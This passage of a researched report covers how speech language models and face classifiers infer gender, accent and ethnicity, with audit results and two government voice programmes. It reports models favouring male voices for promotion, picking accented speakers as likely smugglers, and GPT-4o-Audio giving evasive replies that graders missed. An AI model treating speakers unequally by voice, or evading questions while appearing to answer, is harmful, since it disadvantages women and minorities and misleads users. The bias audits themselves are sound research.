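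In another of their experiments, listeners who heard only the word "hello" chose the right dialect more than 70% of the time. The same man spoke in all three dialects, so the study also shows that dialect does not reliably establish ethnicity. A landlord who wants to turn away Black callers can still act on the ethnicity he perceives, because he will be right often enough for his purpose. Software could do the same with every call to a large letting agency.

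### Asking a speech language model

Older voice assistants convert speech to text and pass the text to a language model, which has no access to the sound of the voice. Newer speech language models process the recording itself, so they can use tone and emphasis. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can also use pitch, resonance and other features that can reveal gender or race. A user can ask the model who is speaking without training a classifier.

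*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could infer eight attributes of a speaker from a recording, including gender, accent, income and weight. The 22,064 recordings came mainly from public lectures, and most of the correct answers came from the speakers' official biographies and public records. The nine models that the paper classes as open-source were right about gender 92.9% of the time on average, but about accent 25.9% of the time. The best model on accent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 54.1%. When the models received only a transcript, their accuracy on most attributes fell below that of random guessing, so they must have been using the sound. Asking a capable model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on accent by as much as 22.1%, which suggests that accent labels will become more accurate as models improve.

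Several models often refused to guess a speaker's income, but only OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio often refused to guess gender or accent. It declined 63% of the questions about gender and 54% of those about accent. No other model refused more than 5% of the gender questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 16% of the accent questions, and the rest refused at most 1%. GPT-4o-Audio gave the right gender in 4% of cases, so about a third of its replies were neither correct nor counted as refusals. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so many of these replies were probably evasions that the grading program missed.

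*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused recordings from the HearSay test to ask AI models about speakers' education, health, income, social class and weight. Xiaomi's Mimo-Audio refused 0.13% of the questions and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni 0.26%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-4o-Audio. These figures do not include gender or accent, but they suggest that some developers have done almost nothing to stop their models from profiling people by voice.

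Even OpenAI's safeguard was inconsistent. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to infer gender. But *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including OpenAI's, for one word describing the speaker's gender, and every model gave a usable answer for at least 161 of 180 recordings. The two teams gave the model different instructions and may have used different versions of it. OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4o Audio, and newer models may behave differently.

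Liu and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the voice or the topic. They used a language model to write 90 first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin, without words that revealed the speaker's gender. A third of the passages were on stereotypically masculine topics, a third on stereotypically feminine topics and a third on neutral topics. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage. Two ordinary gender classifiers labelled all 180 recordings correctly, so the voices were clearly male or female. The table shows how often each speech language model gave the wrong gender, in percent.

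| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

OpenAI's model was wrong in 90% of the clashing cases overall, much worse than chance, so its labels mostly followed the topic. For example, it always labelled a man talking about nurseries in English as "female". Kimi-Audio made no such mistakes in English or Spanish, which shows that a model can use the voice instead. Each figure for a clash comes from at most 20 recordings, so the differences between languages are uncertain, but all five models were biased towards the stereotype.

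The same thing happened when Liu and colleagues had the models summarise each passage in the third person, without asking about gender. In 92% of the summaries, the models used a gendered pronoun for the speaker. With OpenAI's model in English, the share of these that used "she" was 55 percentage points higher for feminine topics than for masculine ones. If a woman dictates a note about engine repair, the summary may therefore call her "he". A high average accuracy can hide such errors, because most tests include few speakers whose topic is stereotypically associated with another gender.

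### Treating speakers differently because of their voice

A model can also identify a speaker's gender correctly and treat the speaker worse because of it. Holtermann and colleagues tested eight models on 1,370 recordings, pairing each male speaker with a female speaker of similar age and accent who said the same thing. The models had to choose which of two words fitted the speaker better, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional", although nothing in the recordings was relevant to the choice.

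The result is a log odds ratio, which is 0 if men and women get the same answers and positive if the answers follow the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.63 for occupations and 0.34 for adjectives. A score of 0.63 means the odds of getting the stereotypically male occupation were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one (e^0.63). At that ratio, a model that chose "lawyer" for 50% of women would choose it for about 65% of men.

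The models that recognised gender better were also more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised it 99% of the time. Llama-Omni and Voxtral, which did about as well as guessing or worse, showed no significant bias. With only eight models, something else about the more capable ones could explain part of the pattern. But it makes sense that a model can't treat women's voices differently if it can't tell them from men's. Developers who improve gender recognition to reduce misgendering may therefore increase this bias.

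Voice also had a stronger effect than a name. When the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript and put a typically male or female name in front, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for occupations fell from 0.63 to 0.23. In another experiment, changing the pitch of the recordings changed the stereotyped answers, so pitch itself was one of the causes.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to infer gender from a voice. But when He and colleagues asked it whether to promote an employee, they found signs of unequal treatment, as in the tests with photographs. They played it 43 synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker." It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (34.8%). When the job was selling makeup, it still recommended promotion more often for male voices (45%) than for female ones (26%). The samples were small,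 and the gap shrank or disappeared in some other versions of the test, so the results show that such bias can occur, but not how common it is.

VoxSafeBench contains a larger test of the same kind. Two speakers give identical accounts of themselves, and the model has to say which is, for example, better suited to be a chief architect. The only fair response is to treat them as equal or decline to choose. Gemini 3 Pro responded fairly to 56.4% of the English questions about occupations when a written description stated the candidates' gender or another characteristic, but to 0.4% when only the voices differed. GPT-4o-Audio did best with voices, at 9.0%.

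An unfair choice could still be random, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted the share of choices that went against the stereotype from the share that followed it. For jobs that mostly women do, the difference reached 44.8 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash. The model also picked the speaker with a non-native accent when asked which of two speakers was more likely to be smuggling explosives.

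The test's format made the models more likely to choose. When the researchers added an explicit neutral option, the average share of fair responses to voices rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. Most of the voices were synthetic. In a partial repeat with human speakers, the share of fair responses was only slightly higher, at 7.4% compared with 4.5%.

Refusing to answer questions about gender does little to prevent this kind of bias. He and colleagues suggest giving a model the recording only if the task requires it, and otherwise going back to the two-step design. A model that sees only the text of a job interview can't favour a deep voice. The text may still contain clues, such as a name or dialect words, and transcription programs make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. The two-step design can therefore replace direct discrimination with a milder indirect kind, but it is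 probably still worthwhile for many tasks.

### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software since 2017 to check where asylum seekers come from. Germany is the only country that actively uses such a system, according to *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the German constitutional law website Verfassungsblog. The software assigns people to a dialect group and is not meant to identify individuals.

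The office uses the software for applicants over 14 who have no identity documents or whose documents look suspect. A staff member calls an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone for two to three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the sounds, their frequency and the sentence structure with statistical models of each dialect. It produces a report such as "85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine, 5% Maghrebi". It covers five large Arabic dialect groups as well as Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken mainly in Afghanistan and Iran. Unlike many face classifiers, it can report "other language" or "other dialect".

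The most detailed official figures come from *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's answer to a parliamentary question in November 2023. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used the software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. In tests, the software recognised about 80% of Arabic dialect samples correctly in 2017 and about 87% in 2023. The office now gives the accuracy as "up to 85%". The software's report did not support the applicant's account in 22% of cases in 2022 and 19% in early 2023, but staff entered these results by hand and the government warns that they are not very reliable.

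If the software is wrong about 13% of the time, it will contradict many people who are telling the truth. Suppose that 93 of 100 applicants are truthful and 7 are not. If the software wrongly contradicts about 12 of the 93 and detects all 7 false accounts, 19 reports fail to support the applicant, the same share as in early 2023, and about 12 of those 19 are mistakes. If it detected only half of the false accounts, 16 of the 100 applicants would have to be untruthful to produce the same 19 reports, and about 11 of the reports would still be mistakes. This calculation assumes that the test results for Arabic also apply to real phone calls and to the other languages, which nobody outside the office can check, but it shows that a contradicting report is weak evidence on its own.

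Even a correct dialect label doesn't establish nationality. People in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan all speak Levantine Arabic, so the software can't tell a Syrian from a Jordanian, although the difference may decide an asylum case. As Verfassungsblog notes, errors are also more likely for people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and those who have spent years in other countries on the way to Germany. The office can't easily exempt them, because it uses the software when it doesn't know where someone comes from.

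*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports that critics call inferring nationality from an accent pseudoscience. That seems too harsh for the first step, recognising the dialect, since the software recognises Arabic dialects far better than chance. It is fairer for the second step, inferring nationality from the dialect. The linguist Mark Liberman, whose consortium supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he is no expert on these languages. The BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

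The German government describes the result as one clue among many, which helps officials ask more specific questions at the asylum hearing, where applicants can dispute it. But if applicants have no documents, there may be little evidence besides their own account, and the office couldn't tell Verfassungsblog how much weight the report carries in the final decision. The refugee organisation PRO ASYL notes in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a comment on a draft law, that the office refused to release its data-protection assessment and the pictures that applicants have to describe, arguing that applicants could use them to cheat. The refusal also makes it hard for applicants to show why the software was wrong when it contradicted their account.

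As of June 2026, the software was still in use and no court cases about it were pending. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated it in 2024, but the results remain unpublished.

### Voice samples from foreigners in Russia

Russia collects foreigners' voices for a different purpose, apparently to let the authorities recognise any foreigner in the country by voice, for instance in a phone call or voice message. Since 1 July 2025, mobile operators there have been cutting off foreign customers who do not provide biometric data, including a voice sample. Troitskiy writes in *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, a report for the human-rights organisation Memorial, that about 2 million foreigners had submitted their data by early that summer.

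This use of voice samples identifies individuals rather than sorting them into groups. The state singles out foreigners by their citizenship, not by how they sound. Some Russian street cameras label ethnicity from faces, but Troitskiy does not report any such use of the voice samples. The rule still treats a group unequally, though the microphone's accuracy would not change whom it applies to.

However, the samples could serve both purposes, as stored face embeddings could. An agency that also knows each speaker's nationality could train an accent classifier on them, then run it on the calls of people who never gave a sample.

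## How often do cameras get gender wrong, and for whom?

The better commercial classifiers have mislabelled the gender of roughly 1% to 6% of people overall in clear photographs. Error rates have been much higher for women with dark skin, older women, young children and transgender people, and a classifier with only two labels is wrong about every non-binary person. Some of these gaps have shrunk since 2017, mainly at companies that researchers had named in published test results.

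### NIST's test of 2015

Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, tested nine algorithms from six developers on 951,766 visa photographs and police mugshots. NIST ran the software as delivered, so the developers could not train it on the test pictures. The best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, was right 96.5% of the time, and the worst 88.1%. One algorithm gave no answer for about 15% of the pictures, and NIST did not count these as errors.

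All nine were less accurate for women than for men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Age made a bigger difference. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on visa photographs for NEC's best algorithm and one from the German company Cognitec.

| Age | NEC, women | NEC, men | Cognitec, women | Cognitec, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 68.0 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 82.8 |
| 21–30 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
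| 51–60 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 99.5 |
| 71–80 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 59.3 | 99.5 |
| 81–90 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 49.2 | 97.6 |

Cognitec's algorithm labelled about half of the women in their eighties as men, but hardly any of the men as women. Some algorithms made the opposite error with children. One from Neurotechnology correctly labelled 90% of girls aged ten or under and 20% of boys, because it labelled most children female.

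Ngan and Grother also compared people from 14 places, using nationality as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Most algorithms did worst on people from Taiwan and Japan, where the errors mostly affected men. Cognitec's algorithm correctly classified 99% of Japanese women aged 11 to 40 but only 79% of the men. Ngan and Grother suggest that slimmer faces, longer hair and less facial hair might explain this, but they did not test it.

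A camera can take many pictures of the same passer-by, so NIST tested whether using several pictures reduces errors. It selected 11,920 people with at least four mugshots from the same twelve months and gave the algorithms one, two, three or four pictures of each. Most algorithms improved with every picture, and the largest improvement halved the error rate. If the errors on different pictures were independent, a majority vote over three pictures would do much better, reducing an error rate of 5% to 0.7%. Many errors must therefore come from something that stays the same between pictures, such as the person's features or hairstyle. Video frames taken a second apart have even more in common than mugshots taken months apart, so they would probably help less.

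Suppose a women's changing room has a camera at the door, and the operator sets the system's threshold to let through no more than 1% of men. Based on the test results, NEC's best algorithm would then turn away 10% of women, and the other algorithms that produced usable scores would turn away between 13% and 31%.

### Gender Shades

None of the places in NIST's comparison was in Africa or the Caribbean, and other test collections had few dark-skinned faces. Women with darker skin made up 4% and 7% of the people in two commonly used collections. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built their own collection for *Gender Shades* from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and where people's skin tones tend to be near the light or dark end of the range.

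A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They determined each person's gender from the name, titles such as "Ms" and the photograph. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the misclassification rates in percent.

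| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means precision. The numbers only add up if they are misclassification rates.)

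The collection contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's classifier labelled about 94 of them as men. Face++'s 0.8% error rate for lighter-skinned men amounts to three people. Of the three services, only IBM's gave confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but often lower for darker-skinned women. Discarding low-scoring labels would therefore have removed some of the errors, but also left more darker-skinned women without a label.

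The overall error rates show little of these differences, especially when the group with more errors is small. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 people and mislabels 9 of the 900 in one group (1%) and 35 of the 100 in another (35%). It makes 44 errors in total, so the developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.6%, although about four fifths of the errors fall on a tenth of the people.

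Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than those from the African ones, which might have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were sharp and consistent and showed people with both lighter and darker skin. The pattern was the same, with Microsoft's classifier mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and nobody else. However, only 91 of the 437 South African members had lighter skin, so the zero error rate for them is less certain.

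### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three soon released new versions of their software. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the classifiers again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added classifiers from Amazon and Kairos.

The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, neither of which mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that the first three companies improved partly because their names had been published, and not only because the whole industry was improving. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too.

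IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women. It counted only labels with a confidence score above 0.99, while the auditors counted every label. Both figures can be right, but IBM's doesn't measure how often a system is wrong when it labels everyone.

In their statements, the companies emphasised more varied training data. They did not publish the data or say what else they had changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the more varied data.

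The classifiers may also have improved more on these portraits than on other pictures. Qiu and colleagues point out that the portraits were publicly available and that companies might in effect have trained on them. When they later ran the portraits through Microsoft's and Amazon's services, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 4.1% and 3.3%. Microsoft's service was now less accurate for darker-skinned men than for darker-skinned women, with an error rate of 6.6%. On the roughly 127,000 mugshot-style photographs in the same study, Microsoft's service mislabelled 3.7% of black women and 0.2% of white men, and Amazon's mislabelled 7.1% and 0.5%. The gaps were much smaller than in 2017, but a black woman was still at least 14 times as likely as a white man to get the wrong label.

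### Transgender and non-binary people

The tests described so far took each person's gender from official records or from observers. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, in *How Computers See Gender* (2019), used people's own descriptions of their gender. They first examined ten commercial services that analyse faces or label pictures. Every service that classified gender offered only two labels, usually "male" and "female". Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine", which describe how a person looks rather than what gender they are.

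The services that gave confidence scores never gave the chosen label a score below 0.5, because the scores for the two labels add up to 1. Clarifai labelled a picture of a young woman next to a statue "feminine" with a score of 0.500002. Some services did not report the score, so a developer using one of them could not tell a near-tie from a clear case.

Scheuerman and colleagues then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. They excluded pictures with heavy filters, several faces or a mostly hidden face, which made the test easier. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. For the last column, they set accuracy at zero without running a test, because neither available label could be right.

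| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 0 |

Amazon's service labelled 134 of the 350 trans men as female. Microsoft's mislabelled 27% of trans men, although by 2018 it had almost stopped mislabelling the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. The improvement for those women evidently did not extend to trans men, whom the earlier audits had not included.

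The hashtags are imperfect labels. Someone who writes #man may be transgender, and someone who writes #transwoman may also be non-binary. Transgender people who say so on Instagram may also differ from those who don't, for example by being at an earlier stage of transition, so the figures don't show how often a shop camera would mislabel transgender customers in general. With 350 pictures per hashtag, chance alone could shift a figure like 70% by about five points either way, but the gap between #man and #transman is far too large for chance to explain.

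Microsoft's service labelled a bearded trans man female in a picture where he was holding up a syringe, apparently of testosterone. Other people had written in their captions that it distressed them when strangers got their gender wrong, and some of the services got it wrong too.

### Which errors could better data reduce?

A developer could probably reduce the errors for darker-skinned women, older women and many transgender people by training on more pictures of them with self-reported labels. People can usually tell that an 80-year-old woman is a woman, so her face and hair must contain enough information for a better classifier to get her right. But for some transgender people, the picture doesn't contain this information. If a trans man looks like a woman to every stranger, more training pictures are unlikely to help.

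A classifier whose only labels are "man" and "woman" mislabels every non-binary person. If 1 person in 100 is non-binary, it can still be 99% accurate overall by labelling every man and woman correctly. A third label would make a correct answer possible, but non-binary people have no common appearance from which software could infer it. The classifier might apply the label to men with long hair and women with short hair, most of whom are not non-binary. An "unclear" label avoids some wrong answers, but only for people whose looks are ambiguous. Researchers have also proposed letting people correct their labels, which is easier in an app than with a street camera.

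### Why are some groups mislabelled more often?

Poor pictures cause errors, but they don't explain most of the gap between groups. The gap also appeared in the South African portraits and in the mugshot-style photographs, which had controlled lighting and a plain grey background. To see how algorithms handle poorer pictures, Ngan and Grother also tested them on 28,231 faces from group photographs on Flickr, where the eyes were typically only about 18 pixels apart. The accuracy of NEC's best algorithm fell from 96.5% on the official photographs to 90.4% on these, and Neurotechnology's fell from 91.9% to 68.7%.

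Skin tone seems to matter less than the Gender Shades results might suggest. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, tested this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), using IBM's gender classifier and 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They separated each picture's brightness from its colour and found that lighter and darker skin differed almost only in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a person's skin without changing anything else. If dark skin caused the errors, lightening it should correct them.

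Changing the skin tone in a photo usually didn't change the gender the classifier assigned. The classifier had mislabelled 33 of the 212 darker-skinned women. Lightening their skin corrected 5 of those labels with one method and 9 with a more realistic one. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women caused at most two new errors. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. That may be slightly too strong, since the more realistic method corrected about a quarter of the errors, but most of the gap in error rates between the two groups must have another cause.

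Hair is a more promising explanation. Of the 33 darker-skinned women the classifier mislabeled, 29 had short hair. It correctly labeled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, compared with 99.5% and 90% for lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, 72% of whom had it, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women.

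These figures imply an accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, accuracy for them would have been about 84%, so their shorter hair accounts for roughly 4 points of the 15-percentage-point gap between the two groups.

Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. The better of these correctly classified only 80% of darker-skinned women, but more than 95% of men and of lighter-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without any information about hair, though hair may still affect a classifier that uses the whole head. Balakrishnan and colleagues later altered features of face pictures and found that hair length, facial hair and age affected the errors, while skin colour did not (*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*,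 2021).

Make-up and face shape may explain part of the rest. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that were enough on their own to produce the label "female" were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up. They suggest that differences in these features between ethnic groups cause the unequal error rates. This evidence is weaker than the skin-tone experiment, because it shows which features a classifier uses but not how changing them affects the error rate. It also comes from a simpler classifier that they trained on pictures of celebrities, many of whom presumably wore make-up.

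Software may also mistake shadows or darker skin for a beard. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) tested a combination of Microsoft's and Amazon's facial-hair labels on men without facial hair. The combined labels were correct for 81 of 100 white men but only 32 of 100 black men. They also wrongly indicated facial hair on some black women. A gender classifier that makes the same mistake would be more likely to label these women male, but the study did not test this.

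Companies prefer to attribute the errors to training data, and this explanation is compatible with the others. If most women in the training pictures are young and light-skinned, with long hair and make-up, the classifier will learn to rely on these features. This would explain the errors for older women and women with short hair, and perhaps why some algorithms labelled Japanese men and small boys female.

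But combining more collections doesn't solve the problem alone. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 466,000 pictures from eight collections, including two of Asian faces and one of Indian film actors, and weighted the two genders to make up for unequal numbers. The classifier was still right about only 83% of black women in the mugshot-style photographs, compared with 99% of white men. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), a classifier trained on the racially balanced FairFace collection was 94.4% accurate on outside pictures, but this is another average. A better test would be to train the same network on two collections that differ only in their share of, say, short-haired black women, and compare the errors.

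Errors also depend on the classifier. Microsoft's service got the gender wrong in 930 pictures of black women. Amazon's service and Qiu and colleagues' own classifier both got 540 of those wrong too. At least one of the two got the other 390 right, so a better classifier could avoid many of the errors without better pictures.

### Does a wrong gender lead to a wrong identity?

The mugshot-style photographs provide little evidence that a camera system is more likely to mistake a woman for someone else if it labels her male. *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* followed up the study by Qiu and colleagues, described in the first section, by counting the actual false matches. The follow-up used the same photographs and gender classifiers, and set the threshold so that 1 in 10,000 pairs of different white men would match.

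When one of the two pictures had the wrong gender label, false matches were rarer for women but slightly more common for black men, rising from about 0.04% to 0.05% of pairs. When both pictures had the wrong label, the rate for black men rose to as much as 0.54%, perhaps because men whom a classifier labels female tend to look alike in some way. Such pairs are very rare, and with Microsoft's classifier they made up 0.01% of all pairs of black men. Too few pictures of white men had the wrong label for a reliable result.

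The researchers also checked whether the software confused mislabelled people with people of the other gender. For each mislabelled picture, they looked for the most similar man and the most similar woman among strangers. On average, mislabelled white women were negligibly more similar to the closest man than to the closest woman. Mislabelled people in the other three groups were on average more similar to the closest stranger of their own recorded gender.

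People with a mixture of right and wrong gender labels had more false non-matches, probably because their hair or the lighting differed between pictures, which could confuse both the gender-labelling and the face-matching software. If so, correcting the gender label would not improve the match.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent audit, Jaiswal and colleagues tested ten open models on seven collections with more than 86,000 pictures in total. Older studies mostly found that classifiers were less accurate for women, but Jaiswal and colleagues found that this depends on the pictures. One fairly simple network was less accurate for men on two collections of celebrities, although each contained equal numbers of men and women. The more complex models generally had smaller gaps in accuracy between men and women. A shop therefore can't safely assume that a classifier's errors will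 be the same on its customers as in a published test, or even favour the same gender.

*Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (2026) assessed the policies and transparency of the companies behind Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI, but did not measure error rates. It criticises Amazon and Face++ for not disclosing their training data and for their treatment of non-binary people, and notes that Google has removed gender labels from its service.

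Neither audit repeats the older designs. Jaiswal and colleagues compared men with women on open models, but did not test the commercial services that Buolamwini and Gebru had audited. Their collections also have no self-reported labels for transgender or non-binary people. The error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 29.5% for trans men (the average in the Instagram test) are for software from 2017 and 2019. Today's services may do much better or, for some groups, hardly better. The high average accuracy of current chatbots doesn't rule out high error rates for small groups. A model with 98.8% accuracy, the best result in the tests of general models described earlier, could in principle mislabel 12% of a group that makes up a tenth of the people.

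## Can ethnicity be read from a face reliably?

Ethnicity can be read from a face only roughly, and only for some groups. Software often agrees with onlookers about whether a face is black, white or East Asian, but it misclassifies about half or more of the faces that onlookers call Southeast Asian or Latino. The known accuracy figures for Chinese systems that detect Uyghurs omit most of the information needed to judge them. If the group being detected makes up 1% of passers-by, a system that correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members would be wrong in 11 of every 12 alerts.

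### What agreement with the labels shows

A classifier trained on FairFace learns to predict which ethnicity Mechanical Turk workers would assign to a face, so its accuracy on their labels doesn't measure how well it detects people's actual ethnicity.

Suppose the workers' labels match people's own descriptions for 80% of faces, and the classifier matches the workers' labels for 90%. The classifier could then match people's own descriptions for anywhere from 70% to 90% of faces. It would match 90% if every disagreement with the workers corrected a mistake, and 70% if every disagreement replaced a correct label with a wrong one. A classifier trained on the workers' labels will probably not correct them very often, so the true figure is likely to be closer to 70%.

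"Race" can also mean several things besides how people describe themselves. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) distinguishes the race people tick on a form, their inner sense of identity, the race they think others see in them, and physical traits such as skin colour. FairFace records only the race that observers perceive, which is not one of these four. Khan and Stinson consider it impossible to determine race reliably from pictures.

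A face contains information about how a person identifies, but how much depends on the group. In the tests described earlier, the FairFace classifier matched volunteers' own descriptions about 90% of the time when sorting them into four groups, though only on studio portraits. Observers in a health survey agreed with nearly everyone who identified as White or Black, but with only about a third of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

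### How far people agree with each other

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of faces on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Girrbach and colleagues found a kappa of 0.654 between two people labelling race and ethnicity. If the eight labels (seven groups and "unclear") were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and this kappa would mean that the two people agreed on about 70% of the pictures.

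They disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. They also often disagreed about who was Black or Latino, and about who was Middle Eastern or South Asian. The classifier's disagreements with them followed much the same pattern.

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), all three annotators agreed on a person's gender in 92.5% of cases, but agreement on ethnicity was only moderate. Even moderate agreement may overstate how reliable the ethnicity labels are, since it may come partly from the annotators' similar backgrounds. Only 14% of the 84 annotators who answered a survey had one of the three darker Fitzpatrick skin types.

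Agreement was much higher in *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of artificial faces showing pain or no pain. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on race and ethnicity, and their answers matched the intended group for 93% and 90.5% of the faces. But software had generated these faces to represent particular groups, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably people can read ethnicity from the mix of faces on a street.

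Researchers can also raise agreement by asking for less detail. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), a study of image generators, merged FairFace's seven groups into three (Black, white, and neither) and added "Cannot Determine". This was sensible for that study, but it wouldn't help someone tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, China's majority group, since many members of both would be labelled "neither".

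### Do all collections mean the same thing by "white"?

Khan and Fu tested this in *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), using four collections of labelled faces, including FairFace. All four had labels equivalent to Black, White, Asian and Indian. Khan and Fu trained the same kind of network on each collection, then had each classifier label the faces in the other three.

The classifier trained on a collection called BFW matched BFW's labels for 90.3% of faces, but FairFace's labels for only 64.1%. The FairFace classifier was more consistent, matching its own collection's labels for 85.7% of faces and the other three collections' labels for 81% on average.

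A classifier may do worse on another collection because it was not trained on similar faces. BFW, for example, contains only 800 different people. To test this explanation, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four collections, the three small classifiers agreed with each other more than the four original ones did, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections follow different rules about who belongs to which group.

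They then gathered pictures of eight peoples and measured how well the four original classifiers agreed on each. The samples were small, with 27 to 49 faces per people.

| People | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Koreans | 0.96 |
| Icelanders | 0.94 |
| Gambians | 0.89 |
| Bengalis | 0.70 |
| Ethiopians | 0.58 |
| Sardinians | 0.49 |
| Filipinos | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Geographically, Ethiopians are as African as Gambians, and Sardinians are as European as Icelanders. According to Khan and Fu, the classifiers agree about people who fit a group's stereotype and disagree about those who don't because the collections contain mostly stereotypical examples of each group. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the labels are right, since four classifiers can learn the same stereotype.

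Khan and Fu did not include Uyghurs. Uyghurs are a Central Asian people, so they would probably be among the harder groups to classify with a list like this one, like the Balochi, who live in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. A classifier trained specifically on Uyghur faces might do better.

### Accuracy by group

For each group, the table shows the percentage of faces that each of three systems labelled the same way as the annotators. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the FairFace classifier on 21,000 new faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested the two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, on about 2,000 FairFace photographs that included some background.

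| Group | FairFace classifier | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
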